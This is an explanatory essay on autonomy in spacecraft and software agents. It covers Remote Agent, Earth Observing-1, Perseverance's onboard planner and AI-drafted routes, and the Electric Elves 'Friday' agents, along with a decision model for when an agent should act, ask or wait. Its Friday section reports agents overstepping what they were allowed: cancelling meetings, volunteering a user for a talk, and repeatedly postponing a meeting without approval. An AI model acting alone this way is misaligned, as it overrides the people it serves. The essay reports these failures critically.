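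Before the flight, the team ran most tests on ordinary computers with a simulated spacecraft, which could run up to 35 times faster than real time. The most realistic equipment was scarce and ran in real time, and on one such system the team completed only ten tests in four weeks. The team reserved that equipment for the planned scenarios and a few safety checks.

Nayak and colleagues report that tests on the simpler equipment found over 800 bugs in six months. Other counts are lower. Bernard and colleagues list 580 formal problem reports over two years, and Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months. Developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which may explain part of the difference.

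From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve every change to the code. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Every change required new tests, and the time for them was shrinking, so the board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and choose a scenario that would avoid it. The mission's managers used the same reasoning when they refused the patch.

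The planner was especially hard to test because a failure could force it to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day trial. The team identified 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change and tested 88 starting times at, near or between them. These tests revealed two more bugs and suggested that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

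### Twelve years on Earth Observing-1

NASA later used onboard planning for routine work on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that photographed the Earth from a height of 705 kilometres. Signal travel time hardly mattered at that distance, but the satellite could communicate with the ground only during short contact windows. A satellite in such an orbit typically has eight ten-minute windows a day, according to *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005). A volcano could erupt and the satellite could pass over it long before anyone on the ground had seen the first picture.

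The software, called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, started from a list of targets sent by scientists. After the satellite photographed a volcano, the software checked 12 of the image's more than 220 colour bands for clouds and hot spots. It could compare the number of hot pixels with the number in an earlier image. If there was new volcanic activity, it kept the image and requested another. The planner then fitted the new observation into the schedule by resolving conflicts one at a time, for example by moving or removing another task. If nothing had changed, the software could discard the image and go on to the next target. Other detectors looked for floods and for ice that was forming or breaking up.

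People still made many of the decisions. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes a weekly process for scheduling these observations. Staff had to upload the details of a possible follow-up image before the detector ran, so the software mostly chose between options that people had prepared. Staff also calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and where it should point, and they managed the momentum of the wheels that turned it.

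This arrangement limited what the software could do. Scientists wanted it to respond to an eruption by taking images on the next five passes, but that required predicting passes weeks ahead. A prediction made two weeks early could be off by a couple of seconds, which is significant when an image takes only eight seconds.

As on Deep Space 1, engineers kept the new software away from essential functions. It ran on the data recorder's processor instead of the main one, and each layer of software repeated the safety limits where possible. But some readings arrived too slowly to run every check, so the engineers left out several checks for time-critical commands.

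JPL reports three main benefits:

- **Speed.** The time needed to react to an event fell from several days to several hours.
- **Cost.** The mission's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and JPL attributes about $1 million of the saving to the software.
- **Data.** For a set of volcano, ice and flood observations, the satellite sent 837 megabytes instead of 97,350, a reduction by a factor of 116.

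The last figure measures the saving in data. JPL treats it as a more than hundredfold increase in scientific return, which is right only if the discarded data had no scientific value. The cost saving is better evidence of practical benefit, though it is also the mission's own estimate.

The software became the satellite's full-time control system in January 2005 and stayed in use until the mission ended in spring 2017. JPL's final totals are 67,104 images and 1,470 runs of the software's event-detection procedure, which found an event in 257 runs (17%). The procedure ran only about once for every 46 images, so the planner mostly carried out observations requested from the ground.

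### How far a short trial goes

Remote Agent ran for 29 hours in its first trial and six in its second. The trials showed that a planner could work on a spacecraft's slow computer and recover from a failure without help. They also revealed a fault that thousands of ground runs had missed. Nicola Muscettola, a computer scientist on the project, took this as a reason to test such software in space. His argument is fair, but finding one hidden fault gives little idea of how many remain.

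Finding rare faults takes much longer trials. By July 2005, the Earth Observing-1 software had experienced about 25 anomalies in 22 months, and four of them caused the mission to lose images. The most common cause was an error in the software's model of the satellite. At roughly one anomaly a month, a 35-hour trial would usually have ended without one.

Which failures a trial tests matters as well as how long it runs. Remote Agent handled all four simulated failures, but its designers had chosen them and had included the hardware involved in its models. The two real problems, the stuck threads and the lost message, lay outside those models, and it solved neither. Its team was also watching throughout, so the trial could not show how the software would perform if left unattended for days.

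Years of success with one machine may not carry over to another. Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that the tests for Earth Observing-1 were mostly complete scenarios with variations. They judged this insufficient for the Perseverance rover's onboard planner, which has less predictable activities and a more variable environment. Its engineers therefore concentrated on testing each capability separately.

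## What Mars rovers decide for themselves and what waits for Earth

Perseverance has worked under an onboard planner since 5 October 2023, whereas Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for a total of about a day and a half. The rover also steers itself for most of its driving. People on Earth still choose where it goes, what it studies and which risks it may take.

Planners on Earth have orbital images of the whole region, but they see the ground in front of the rover only after a delay. The rover's navigation software covers just the next 15 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, but it can use camera images immediately. So people plan the general route, and the rover usually deals with individual rocks.

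### One planning cycle

Perseverance's work follows a cycle that takes at least one sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes:

1. The rover finishes its work and sends images and readings. These show where it stopped, what surrounds it and how much charge its battery has left.
2. Scientists choose what to study next. Rover planners, the people who drive the rover, sketch a route as a series of waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the usual spacing as no more than 100 metres.
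3. Engineers run the commands through a simulation, which predicts the rover's positions and any hazards on the way.
4. An antenna on Earth sends the commands.
5. The rover carries them out alone, making the choices that the plan leaves open.
6. The results return, and people use them to start the next plan.

Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, puts the average planning time at 6.5 hours, against a goal of five.

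A short delay in this cycle can set the rover's work back a whole sol. Suppose the rover listens for a new plan once each morning, and the team finishes ten minutes too late. The rover then can't receive the plan for another 24 hours and 30 minutes. Late data can cause the same delay. If the images from the end of a drive don't arrive in time for the planning shift, the team doesn't know exactly where the rover stopped, so it can't safely order another drive or lower the arm onto a rock. The team can still schedule work that doesn't depend on position, such as watching the sky.

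The length of the sol adds to the problem. For a team that works fixed hours, the rover's evening comes 40 minutes later each day, and six hours later after nine days. Data that arrived before breakfast last week may arrive in the afternoon this week, too late for that day's shift.

Planners therefore often write instructions for several sols at once, especially before weekends and holidays. NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive* describes how the team planned three sols of driving for Perseverance in a single day at the end of the rover's first year on Mars. The rover drove 509.75 metres without help from Earth, 319.79 of them on the second sol. The planners had to write the later drives without knowing exactly where the earlier ones would end. They also had three times as many path segments to check in one working day.

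### Drive modes

Rover planners choose a drive mode for each part of a drive. The mode determines what the rover does about an obstacle that its own terrain map shows. Maimone and colleagues give the distance driven in each mode through sol 1710, which was 11 December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does about a mapped obstacle | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around it | 31,857 m | 75.28% |
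| Guarded | Stops before it | 257 m | 0.61% |
| Unguarded | Ignores the map and follows the path from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.42% |

A fourth mode, which avoids only the areas people have marked as forbidden, had never been used on Mars. The three distances add up to about 300 metres less than the 42.3-kilometre total, and the paper does not explain the gap.

Suppose a rock blocks a 100-metre route after 40 metres. In the first mode, the rover drives around the rock and continues. In guarded mode, it stops and waits for a new plan before driving the remaining 60 metres. In unguarded mode, it keeps to the path, so its safety depends on people having checked that path beforehand. Other limits, such as those on motor current, can still stop it. The wait for a new plan may explain why planners so rarely use guarded mode.

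Planners let the rover steer itself for three quarters of the distance. It averaged 82.45 metres an hour in unguarded mode and about 10 metres an hour more when it steered itself, so they gave up no speed. Verma, Maimone and colleagues explain in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that a second computer processes the images in milliseconds, so the rover can analyse the ground while it moves.

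Planners choose the mode to suit the terrain, so the split doesn't show that self-steering is safer or faster on the same ground. It also doesn't show that the rover made three quarters of the decisions, because people chose the waypoints even when the rover chose the path between them.

NASA often gives a higher figure, saying that the rover has done more than 90% of its driving autonomously. Verma and colleagues count a drive as autonomous if the rover mapped the terrain, even in unguarded mode, where it ignored the map. Through sol 1265, self-steering made up 75.08% of the distance, guarded driving 0.61%, and unguarded driving with mapping 15.31%, for a total of 91%. About a sixth of the distance counted as autonomous was therefore on paths that people had drawn.

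These distances are also commanded distances. IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* gives a total of 39.96 kilometres by 11 December 2025, compared with 42.3 kilometres commanded. Wheel slip may account for part of the difference, since a wheel that spins in sand covers less ground than commanded.

On 11 October 2026, sol 2006, Perseverance's odometer reached 45.22 kilometres, breaking the Opportunity rover's record of 45.16 kilometres for driving on another world, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Maimone, a deputy team chief for the rover's robotic operations, said that it had set the record by "making its own decisions about the path". If the split between driving modes has stayed about the same, the rover chose its own path for roughly three quarters of the distance, between waypoints that people had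 picked.

### When stopping is normal and when it does harm

Perseverance's engineers use the word "fault" for any unplanned interruption of a driving command, but many faults are harmless. They expect every self-steered drive to end with one, because the rover drives as far as it can until its time runs out. Stopping because the software can't find a path is usually normal too, since it means the rover has avoided an obstacle nobody knew about. The number of faults is therefore a poor measure of how well the rover drives.

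Limits can also be too strict. The navigation software originally excluded slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on how a test rover had performed in pure sand. This caused little trouble on the crater floor, but from March to May 2024 the rover was on steeper, rockier ground where the software found no usable path, and people had to guide it by hand for two months. Engineers then ran many simulations under varied conditions. The results supported a higher limit, and the rover later steered itself up slopes of more than 20 degrees.

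When engineers sent Perseverance new driving software in August 2025, they had not finished testing it, because some motors from the test rover on Earth were being used for wear tests. They left each new feature switched off until it had passed its tests. The Perseverance team has sent only two small patches to running software, about one every 30 months, while the Curiosity team sent 13 in ten years. Perseverance's managers were more cautious because they wanted the rover to last long enough to deliver its samples to a future lander.

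Stopping can itself damage the rover. When a wheel motor stalls against a rock, the brakes may close while the motor is still turning too fast, which wears them down. Engineers allow each motor five such hard stops over the mission. By sol 1052, one steering motor had made three in 156 sols, so the team halted driving to find the cause. Pairs of brakes shared a control channel, and the brake on a stalled motor couldn't close until the other motor in the pair had stopped. Engineers changed nine settings so that the rover would slow the motor before braking. Maimone and colleagues report that settings meant to prevent hard stops went on to trigger motor faults on easy ground.

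### Keep-out zones

The navigation software recognises large rocks and steep slopes by their shape, but it can't recognise soft sand. So rover planners mark areas of soft sand as keep-out zones on the rover's map.

A keep-out zone protects the rover only if the rover knows where it is. Small errors in its estimated position add up as it drives, so the software keeps a running estimate of how large the total error could be. It enlarges every keep-out zone by that distance. If a corridor between two zones is w metres wide and the possible error is u metres, then:

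usable width = w − 2u

Suppose the corridor is 20 metres wide and the possible error grows by 2 metres for every 100 metres driven. After 250 metres the error could be 5 metres to either side, which leaves 10 metres of usable width. After 500 metres no usable width remains on the rover's map, although the ground between the zones is as safe as before. NASA reports that real corridors can shrink by tens of metres.

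Each time people send new driving instructions, they locate the rover precisely on the map and reset its position error to zero. Until the next reset, the area in which the rover may drive keeps shrinking. This is a sensible way to handle a long response delay, because it restricts driving near hazards more as the rover's position becomes less certain. But the rover may stop for lack of a path when it could have continued safely.

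### Slip limits and the featureless ground

Wheels can turn without moving the rover forward. Slip is the share of wheel travel lost in this way:

slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance the wheels rolled)

Planners set a limit on wheel slip, and the rover stops if it exceeds that limit, because wheels that keep spinning can dig themselves in. At 94% slip, ten metres of rolling moves the rover only 60 centimetres. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

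Perseverance drove onto such ground in September and October 2024 on Summerland Trail, a slope that had looked easy in the images. Many drives stopped early even after planners raised the slip limit above 50%. The planners moved the route to the northern side, where rocks showed through the sand, and had the rover drive across the slope and sometimes backwards. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, and the scientists gave up and chose other targets.

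To calculate slip, the rover must measure how far it has moved. It does this by tracking how features on the ground shift between successive camera images, a method known as visual odometry. This worked in 99.83% of attempts through sol 1710. But on sols 1339 and 1342, in late 2024, the rover crossed ground where the software found too few features to track, and both drives stopped. On the second drive, tracking failed 21 times in 50 metres.

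For the next drive, on sol 1347, planners replaced the usual protection against tracking failures with a weaker rule that let the rover continue as long as it measured its movement successfully at least once every 20 metres. According to the design specifications, the rover could free itself even after rolling its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The two earlier drives had also shown that the ground was firm, so the wheels were unlikely to sink. Tracking still failed at times over the first 26 metres, then worked normally once the rover reached more varied ground.

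This was a reasonable way to relax a safety rule, because the planners had a physical reason for the new limit and recent evidence from the same ground, and they changed the rule for a particular drive. The rover could not have made the change itself because it had no authority to override its own protection. Waiting for people was slow, though. The three drives were spread over eight sols, but the stretch was only 75 metres long, less than an hour's driving at the rover's usual speed.

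The case also shows the limits of an average success rate. Tracking failed 34 times in those 75 metres, which made up about 0.2% of the distance but accounted for 42% of all the failures in the mission so far. The failures came together because they had a common cause, so the high average did not indicate that tracking could fail repeatedly on one drive.

### What the onboard planner may change

For more than two years after landing, Perseverance followed a timed command sequence that also scheduled its sleep and heating, so it wasted time and energy whenever an activity finished early. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities used an average of 28% fewer resources than planned.

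People send the onboard planner a list of activities, specifying when each may start, what must happen first and how much battery charge must remain. The planner takes the activities in order of priority and puts each one in the first place in the schedule that satisfies all the conditions. Unlike Remote Agent's planner, it never revises an earlier placement, so it may miss the best schedule, but it needs less computing time on a 133-megahertz processor that also runs the rest of the rover.

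Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, lists the events that make the planner draw up a new schedule:

- a new plan takes effect;
- the rover wakes up;
- an activity fails, breaks off or has waited too long to start;
- an activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled;
- a timer runs out, about once an hour while the rover is awake.

A second program handles smaller differences from the plan without making a new schedule. Suppose the rover must take pictures after a drive that is due to end at 12:30. If the drive ends at 12:00, the program can start the pictures early, and the rover can go to sleep half an hour sooner. If the motors are colder than expected, the program can heat them for longer and start the drive later.

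The planner may change when activities start, when the rover sleeps and how long it heats its equipment. It may also leave out activities that people have marked as optional, but it may not invent new activities or change what an activity does. Waldram says the team reassured scientists that they would still control the content of their observations and when each was allowed. The changes in timing sometimes helped the scientists. In one case, the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

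By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans from Earth covering 656 sols and had gone through 10,688 scheduling cycles, or about 28 per plan. All of these cycles ran within conditions that people had set.

### A rollout in stages

The team introduced the planner in three stages, which it called "crawl, walk, run".

The first stage was testing. Engineers took plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars, converted them to the new format and ran them in simulation. Between May and July 2023, they ran three trials on Mars. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and scheduled only dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleep, heating and contact windows, still with dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran real activities for a whole sol. In August, the team rehearsed with the test rover on Earth.

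The second stage began on 5 October 2023, when the planner took over normal operations. It could stretch, shorten or shift activities but had to keep them in the same order. In the third stage it could also reorder them within limits set by people, make drives longer and add optional activities. The team never used some functions, such as automatic limits on data volume, because it judged that they were not worth the effort of testing and preparation.

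More than 150 staff took a training course before the planner went into service. For about six months, each planning team also included a specialist who understood how the planner would behave. The training and support mattered because people now had to predict the effects of the conditions they set instead of reading a list of fixed times. A condition that is too tight can block an activity, and one that is too loose can let an earlier activity run so long that a later one can't happen.

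The new system's record has been good. Waldram counted 25 anomaly reports connected with it by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. People on the ground had found most of these anomalies before they could affect the rover. By September 2025, no anomaly had forced the team to return to the old method, although the team did go back to it when Mars passed behind the Sun and during a software update.

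### How much energy it saved

The planner saves energy mainly by letting the rover sleep sooner and by avoiding unnecessary heating. Optional activities run only if enough time and energy remain, so they give a rough idea of the gain. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of them ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the activities in the main plans. That figure is for extra activities, not energy saved, and some of them might have fit into a traditional plan. The high success rate suggests that forecasts on Earth were still too cautious.

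The benefit Chien considers more valuable is that the rover finishes multi-sol work sooner, because it has more charge left in its battery and spends fewer sols just recharging. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that idle time fell significantly. Overall scientific productivity rose by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

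The rover wastes some of the energy it saves, because the planner keeps the computer awake when the battery is nearly full to prevent overcharging. The team can reduce this waste by offering more optional activities or by letting the battery run lower before it recharges.

### Choosing a target and finding a position

After a drive, Perseverance may be surrounded by rocks that nobody on Earth has seen. Its AEGIS software can pick one from camera images, using criteria scientists set in advance, and point an instrument at it. The PIXL instrument, which studies rocks with X-rays, can adapt its measurements to what it finds. These are good decisions to delegate because a poor choice usually wastes little more than one measurement, while asking Earth could waste a sol.

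Finding the rover's position has more serious consequences, because the keep-out zones depend on it. On 2 February 2026, sol 1762, Perseverance did this itself after driving 159 metres. It took five pairs of images, and software turned them into a view from above and matched them with an orbital map that people had sent in December. The rover then corrected its position estimate and reduced the estimated error, which until then had required help from Earth. The engineers want to use this method for drives of a kilometre or more on a single plan.

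The calculation runs on a commercial processor that engineers installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. It is more than 20 times faster than the rover's main computers, but its memory has no protection against radiation. Engineers noticed a memory fault when repeated runs on identical data gave slightly different positions, less than a millimetre apart. They found at least 46 memory cells that could change from 1 to 0 within seconds, and wrote software to stop the program from using the affected areas.

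They also required two runs to agree before the rover accepted a position. At first the positions had to match exactly, but the engineers later allowed a difference of about 10 centimetres in case more memory cells failed during a run. On 2 February the first run failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical results, so the rover accepted the new position. On 16 February the first two runs agreed.

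Agreement between two runs is a good test for random memory errors, which are unlikely to change both runs in the same way, but it can't detect an error that both runs share. If the software matches the images to the wrong part of the map, it will probably make the same mistake on the second run. The rover would then shrink its keep-out zones while placing them incorrectly. Two successful trials are too few to show how often this might happen.

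### The routes planned with Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The planning took place on Earth, where JPL engineers gave the model data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, joined ten-metre segments into a route, reviewed and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

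People then ran the route through the simulation, which modelled more than 500,000 variables, and compared it with ground-level images that Claude had not seen. The images showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* describes the changes as minor. JPL's announcement says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which fits the first draft better than the route sent to Mars.

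During the drives, the rover's navigation software steered around obstacles between the waypoints, as it does on other self-steered drives. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Claude's plan was at level 5 and the steering on Mars was at level 7. People could have corrected a mistake in Claude's route before sending the route to Mars, but could only review the rover's steering afterwards.

Planning with Claude could shorten the human part of the cycle, but not the delay between Earth and Mars. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that it would halve the time needed to plan a route. If route planning took two of the 6.5 hours, for example, that would save one hour. The rover would gain a sol only if the saved hour let the planners send a plan in time for a contact they would otherwise have missed. The more certain benefit is less work for the planners.

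Two drives give little evidence about how good the routes were. Their lengths were ordinary for Perseverance, which averaged 170 metres over one series of 26 drives across the delta. No human-planned drive covered the same ground for comparison. NASA does not appear to have announced any more AI-planned drives by early December 2026.

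## Deciding whether to act, ask, wait or buy time

The engineers who plan Perseverance's work know roughly when the rover will next hear from them, because antenna bookings and the position of Mars are known in advance. People in an office are less predictable, and may answer one question in five minutes and the next in two days. An agent that asks them something has to decide how long to wait without knowing when or whether they will answer.

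A research group at the University of Southern California faced this problem around 2000, when it began using software agents called Electric Elves for its own daily routine (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*). Each person had an agent called Friday that could postpone a meeting if its user was late, volunteer the user for a research talk and order lunch. Friday could also ask its user questions on a computer screen or handheld device. Users usually had better information than Friday about whether they would make it to a meeting, but they didn't want to answer questions all day.

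### Four failures

When a decision came up, the first version of Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From these examples it learned two decision trees (branching sets of tests), one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to ask the user first.

Whenever the second tree led to a question, Friday waited indefinitely for the answer. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because the missing person's Friday was still waiting for a reply and had not notified them. The team then added a timeout so that Friday acted by itself after five minutes without an answer. This helped, but four serious failures followed once the agents were running around the clock.

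Tambe's software assistant, Friday, wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Even if cancelling had been right in most similar cases, wrongly cancelling this meeting was much worse than asking a question. An agent therefore has to consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

Pynadath's software assistant, Friday, cancelled his group's weekly research meeting when he hadn't answered its question within five minutes. Friday had learned nothing about the meeting in that time, so it was no better able to decide than when it had asked. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes would have taken a little of everyone's time and given Pynadath longer to answer.

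Another Friday agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. It was applying a learned rule correctly, and each postponement caused little disruption by itself. But the agent should have planned the whole sequence, since one long postponement would have disturbed people only once.

Finally, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. It had again generalised from too few examples, and the timeout had again forced a choice. People took about two days on average to decide whether to give a talk, so five minutes without an answer was normal. A timeout has to match how long people usually need for that kind of question.

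### The value of each choice

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed timeout with a model that compares the expected value of different plans. In slightly simpler notation, it uses these quantities:

- H(t) is the expected value of the person's decision if it arrives at time t, allowing for the chance and cost of a mistake.
- A(t) is the expected value of the agent's own decision at time t.
- p(t) describes when a reply is likely. The area under its curve up to any time is the probability of a reply by then.
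- S(T) is the probability that no reply has arrived by time T.
- W(t) is the total wait cost by time t, such as the time colleagues have lost in the meeting room.

An agent that acts immediately gets the value of its own decision, less any wait cost so far:

act at once = A(0) − W(0)

An agent can also ask, wait until time T and then decide by itself if nobody has answered:

ask, then take over at T = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [A(T) − W(T)]

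The integral adds up the value of a reply at each moment before T, weighted by how likely a reply is at that moment. The last term covers the case in which no reply comes by T, so the agent has incurred the full loss from waiting and must still decide on its own. Waiting without limit is the special case in which T is infinite.

The agent can also buy time, for example by postponing the meeting. In the model this moves the clock back. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the cost of further waiting is again what it was 15 minutes before the start. Suppose the agent buys time at moment b, paying a price D, and the clock moves back by v. The total cost of a reply at a later time t is then:

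cost with bought time = W(b) + [W(t − v) − W(b − v)] + D

This follows the signs in the paper's table of formulas. The main text reverses the signs of the two bracketed terms, which must be a mistake, because a longer wait would then reduce the cost.

Suppose waiting t minutes causes a loss of t² ÷ 100, which grows faster and faster. A reply after 50 minutes would mean a loss of 25. If the agent moves the clock back by 20 minutes at the half-hour mark, the loss is 9 for the first 30 minutes and 9 − 1 = 8 for the last 20, or 17 in total, plus the loss D from buying time. Buying time is worthwhile if D is less than 8.

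If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate, a postponement gains nothing. The next hour does as much harm after the postponement as it would have before, and the agent has incurred D for no benefit. The agent needs a different kind of pause, one that reduces the harm done by each hour of waiting. For example, the Waymo cars that pulled over and parked during the San Francisco power failure still had to wait, but they no longer blocked a traffic lane.

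### When to stop waiting

The model gives a simple rule for choosing T. Let G = H − A be the quality gap, or how much better the person's decision is than the agent's. Let r be the reply rate, so a person with a constant rate of 2 an hour takes half an hour to reply on average. Let w(t) be the marginal wait cost, the cost per hour of waiting at time t.

Now suppose no reply has come and the agent considers waiting one more minute. The chance of a reply in that minute is about r ÷ 60, and a reply would improve the decision by G. The expected gain is therefore r × G ÷ 60, and the cost is w(t) ÷ 60. The extra minute is worth it as long as r × G is greater than w(t). If the marginal cost keeps rising, the agent should stop waiting when:

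w(T) = r × G

Calculus gives the same answer. If H and A stay constant, the plan's value changes with T at the rate S(T) × [r × G − w(T)]. S(T) is always positive here, so the value rises while r × G is larger than w(T) and falls afterwards.

Suppose the quality gap is 4 and the person takes an hour to reply on average, so r × G is 4 an hour. The loss from waiting starts at 1 an hour and rises by 1 every hour. The agent should take over after 3 hours, when that loss reaches 4 an hour. If the person replied twice as fast on average, the limit would be 7 hours. The limit is longer for a quick responder because each further minute of waiting is more likely to bring an answer. The agent would rarely wait the full 7 hours, since a quick responder usually answers well before then.

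The result is different when the wait cost is steady and replies are memoryless. "Memoryless" means that the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited. Then neither side of the comparison ever changes. If the first minute of waiting is worthwhile, so is every later one, and if the first isn't worthwhile, the agent should never have started. The formula for asking and taking over at T becomes:

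value = S(T) × (value of acting at once) + [1 − S(T)] × (value of waiting without limit)

This is a weighted average of the value of acting at once and the value of waiting throughout, so no finite timeout can beat the better of the two. Scerri and colleagues similarly conclude that, under these conditions, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person indefinitely.

A finite timeout therefore needs a reason. One possible reason is that each further minute of waiting does more harm, as when people start to gather in a meeting room. Another is that silence makes a reply less likely. Suppose the person is equally likely to be at a desk, where replies take five minutes on average, or asleep and unable to reply tonight. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that the person is at the desk has fallen from 50% to 12%. With a quality gap of 4 and a steady loss of 0.1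 per minute of waiting, the agent should give up after about 9.7 minutes, because a reply has become too unlikely to justify waiting longer.

Friday's five-minute limit didn't take account of any of this. Users took an average of five minutes to answer questions on their computer screens and an hour to answer those on handheld devices. If reply times were exponentially distributed, the timeout would have expired without an answer for 37% of the questions on screens and 92% of those on handhelds. So Friday would almost always have decided alone when its user was away from the office, which is also when it had the least information about the user's plans. It's worth checking fixed timeouts in current agent software against users' reply times in the same way.

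### A worked example

Suppose an agent managing an online shop discovers at night that a supplier has changed its prices, and the agent has to set new prices for the shop. The owner's choice of prices would be worth 10 and the agent's 6. Each hour with the old prices costs the shop 1, and the owner takes 8 hours to reply on average. The hourly cost and the chance of a reply in any given hour stay constant.

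Acting at once gives 6, while waiting gives 10 − 8 = 2. Acting at once is also right under the stopping rule, because r × G is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 an hour, which is less than the 1 an hour lost by waiting. If the agent waits up to 4 hours for an answer and then acts, the expected value is about 4.4, between the two.

The agent can also take the affected products off sale. This costs 1 immediately and reduces the wait cost to 0.2 an hour. The value of this option is 10 − 1 − (8 × 0.2) = 7.4, the best of the three choices. Pausing sales makes it worthwhile to wait for a person's answer that would otherwise come too late to be useful.

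If the owner replies in 2 hours on average, waiting gives 8 and pausing gives 10 − 1 − 0.4 = 8.6. Asking is now better than acting even without a pause.

Suppose the owner takes 8 hours again, but the agent's new prices also carry a 1% chance of a loss of 500 that the shop can never recover. The owner would notice the problem and avoid it. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500 = 5, so acting at once is worth only 1.

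| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait | Ask and pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reply 2 hours | 6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Mean reply 8 hours | 6 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Mean reply 24 hours | 6 | −14 | 4.2 |
| Mean reply 8 hours, 1% chance of losing 500 | 1 | 2 | 7.4 |

Without the rare loss, the pause is the best choice when the mean reply time is between 1.25 and 15 hours. If replies are faster, the pause costs more than it saves. If they are slower, the wait cost, even reduced by the pause, adds up to more than the owner's better choice is worth. Scerri and colleagues likewise found, in a model with accelerating costs, that postponements had the most value when the chance of a reply was neither very high nor very low.

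An agent that acts at once takes a 1% risk of losing 500 every time. The average loss is 5, but a shop that can't survive losing 500 should not treat that risk as equivalent to a certain loss of 5. Such a shop has a stronger reason to pause than the averages in the table show.

### When a choice cannot be undone

Even without the risk of a rare disaster, an agent also has a reason to delay an irreversible action, because it can still act later if it waits but can't undo the action once taken. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open while more information may arrive "option value".

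An agent is deciding whether to delete a set of old customer records. Deleting them saves 10 if nobody needs them. There is a 2% chance that somebody does, and the loss would then be 200. The expected value of deleting them now is (0.98 × 10) − (0.02 × 200) = 5.8. This is positive, so an agent that only checks whether an action is better than doing nothing would delete them.

If the agent asks first, it can keep the records when somebody needs them. Suppose waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 2 in total. Asking is then worth (0.98 × 10) − 2 = 7.8. Keeping the choice open avoids an expected loss of 4, which is more than the 2 lost by waiting, so asking is better even though deletion would very probably have been fine.

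The answer changes if the agent can restore the records from a backup at a loss of 5. Immediate deletion is then worth 9.8 − (0.02 × 5) = 9.7, which beats asking. Even if making the backup subtracted another 1, the total would be 8.7. Making an action reversible can be better than buying time, because the agent continues its work and the person can correct it later. Scerri and colleagues suggested extending their model to let the agent make a decision that the user could reverse.

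The quality gap in the stopping rule already includes option value. In the example with the records, the person's decision is worth 9.8 and the agent's 5.8, so the gap of 4 contains the whole benefit of keeping the choice open, and adding a separate term for option value would count it twice. The rule does need another term if the agent learns something useful while it waits. The agent should then stop waiting when the marginal wait cost equals r × G plus the rate at which its own decision is improving. The person's judgement can also improve with time. As a meeting approached, Friday's users could predict more accurately whether they would be on time, so it was sometimes better for Friday to wait before asking when the meeting was still a long way off.

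Delay has option value only if useful information may arrive in the meantime. Delay can also eliminate options. For example, a satellite that waits for permission to photograph an eruption may miss it. An agent should therefore consider which of its choices, including doing nothing, it could still reverse later.

### Seven months in an office

Scerri and colleagues applied their model using a Markov decision process, which describes the situations an agent may meet, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the value of each result. A computer uses this description to calculate the best action in every situation, taking later steps into account. Friday's version for a meeting had 2,800 situations, which combined details such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. A typical plan was to ask the user, wait, and then postpone the meeting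 by 15 minutes if there was still no answer.

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. The agents also ran seven auctions to choose speakers for research talks and picked the speaker in five of them. People decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a visitor who was new to the group.

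None of the four serious failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging evidence from months of real use, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model's calculations. The team did not run the old and new versions side by side, and the users included the researchers who built the system. The new version also had a fixed rule against postponing a meeting a fourth time, which alone would have prevented a repeat of the 50 postponements.

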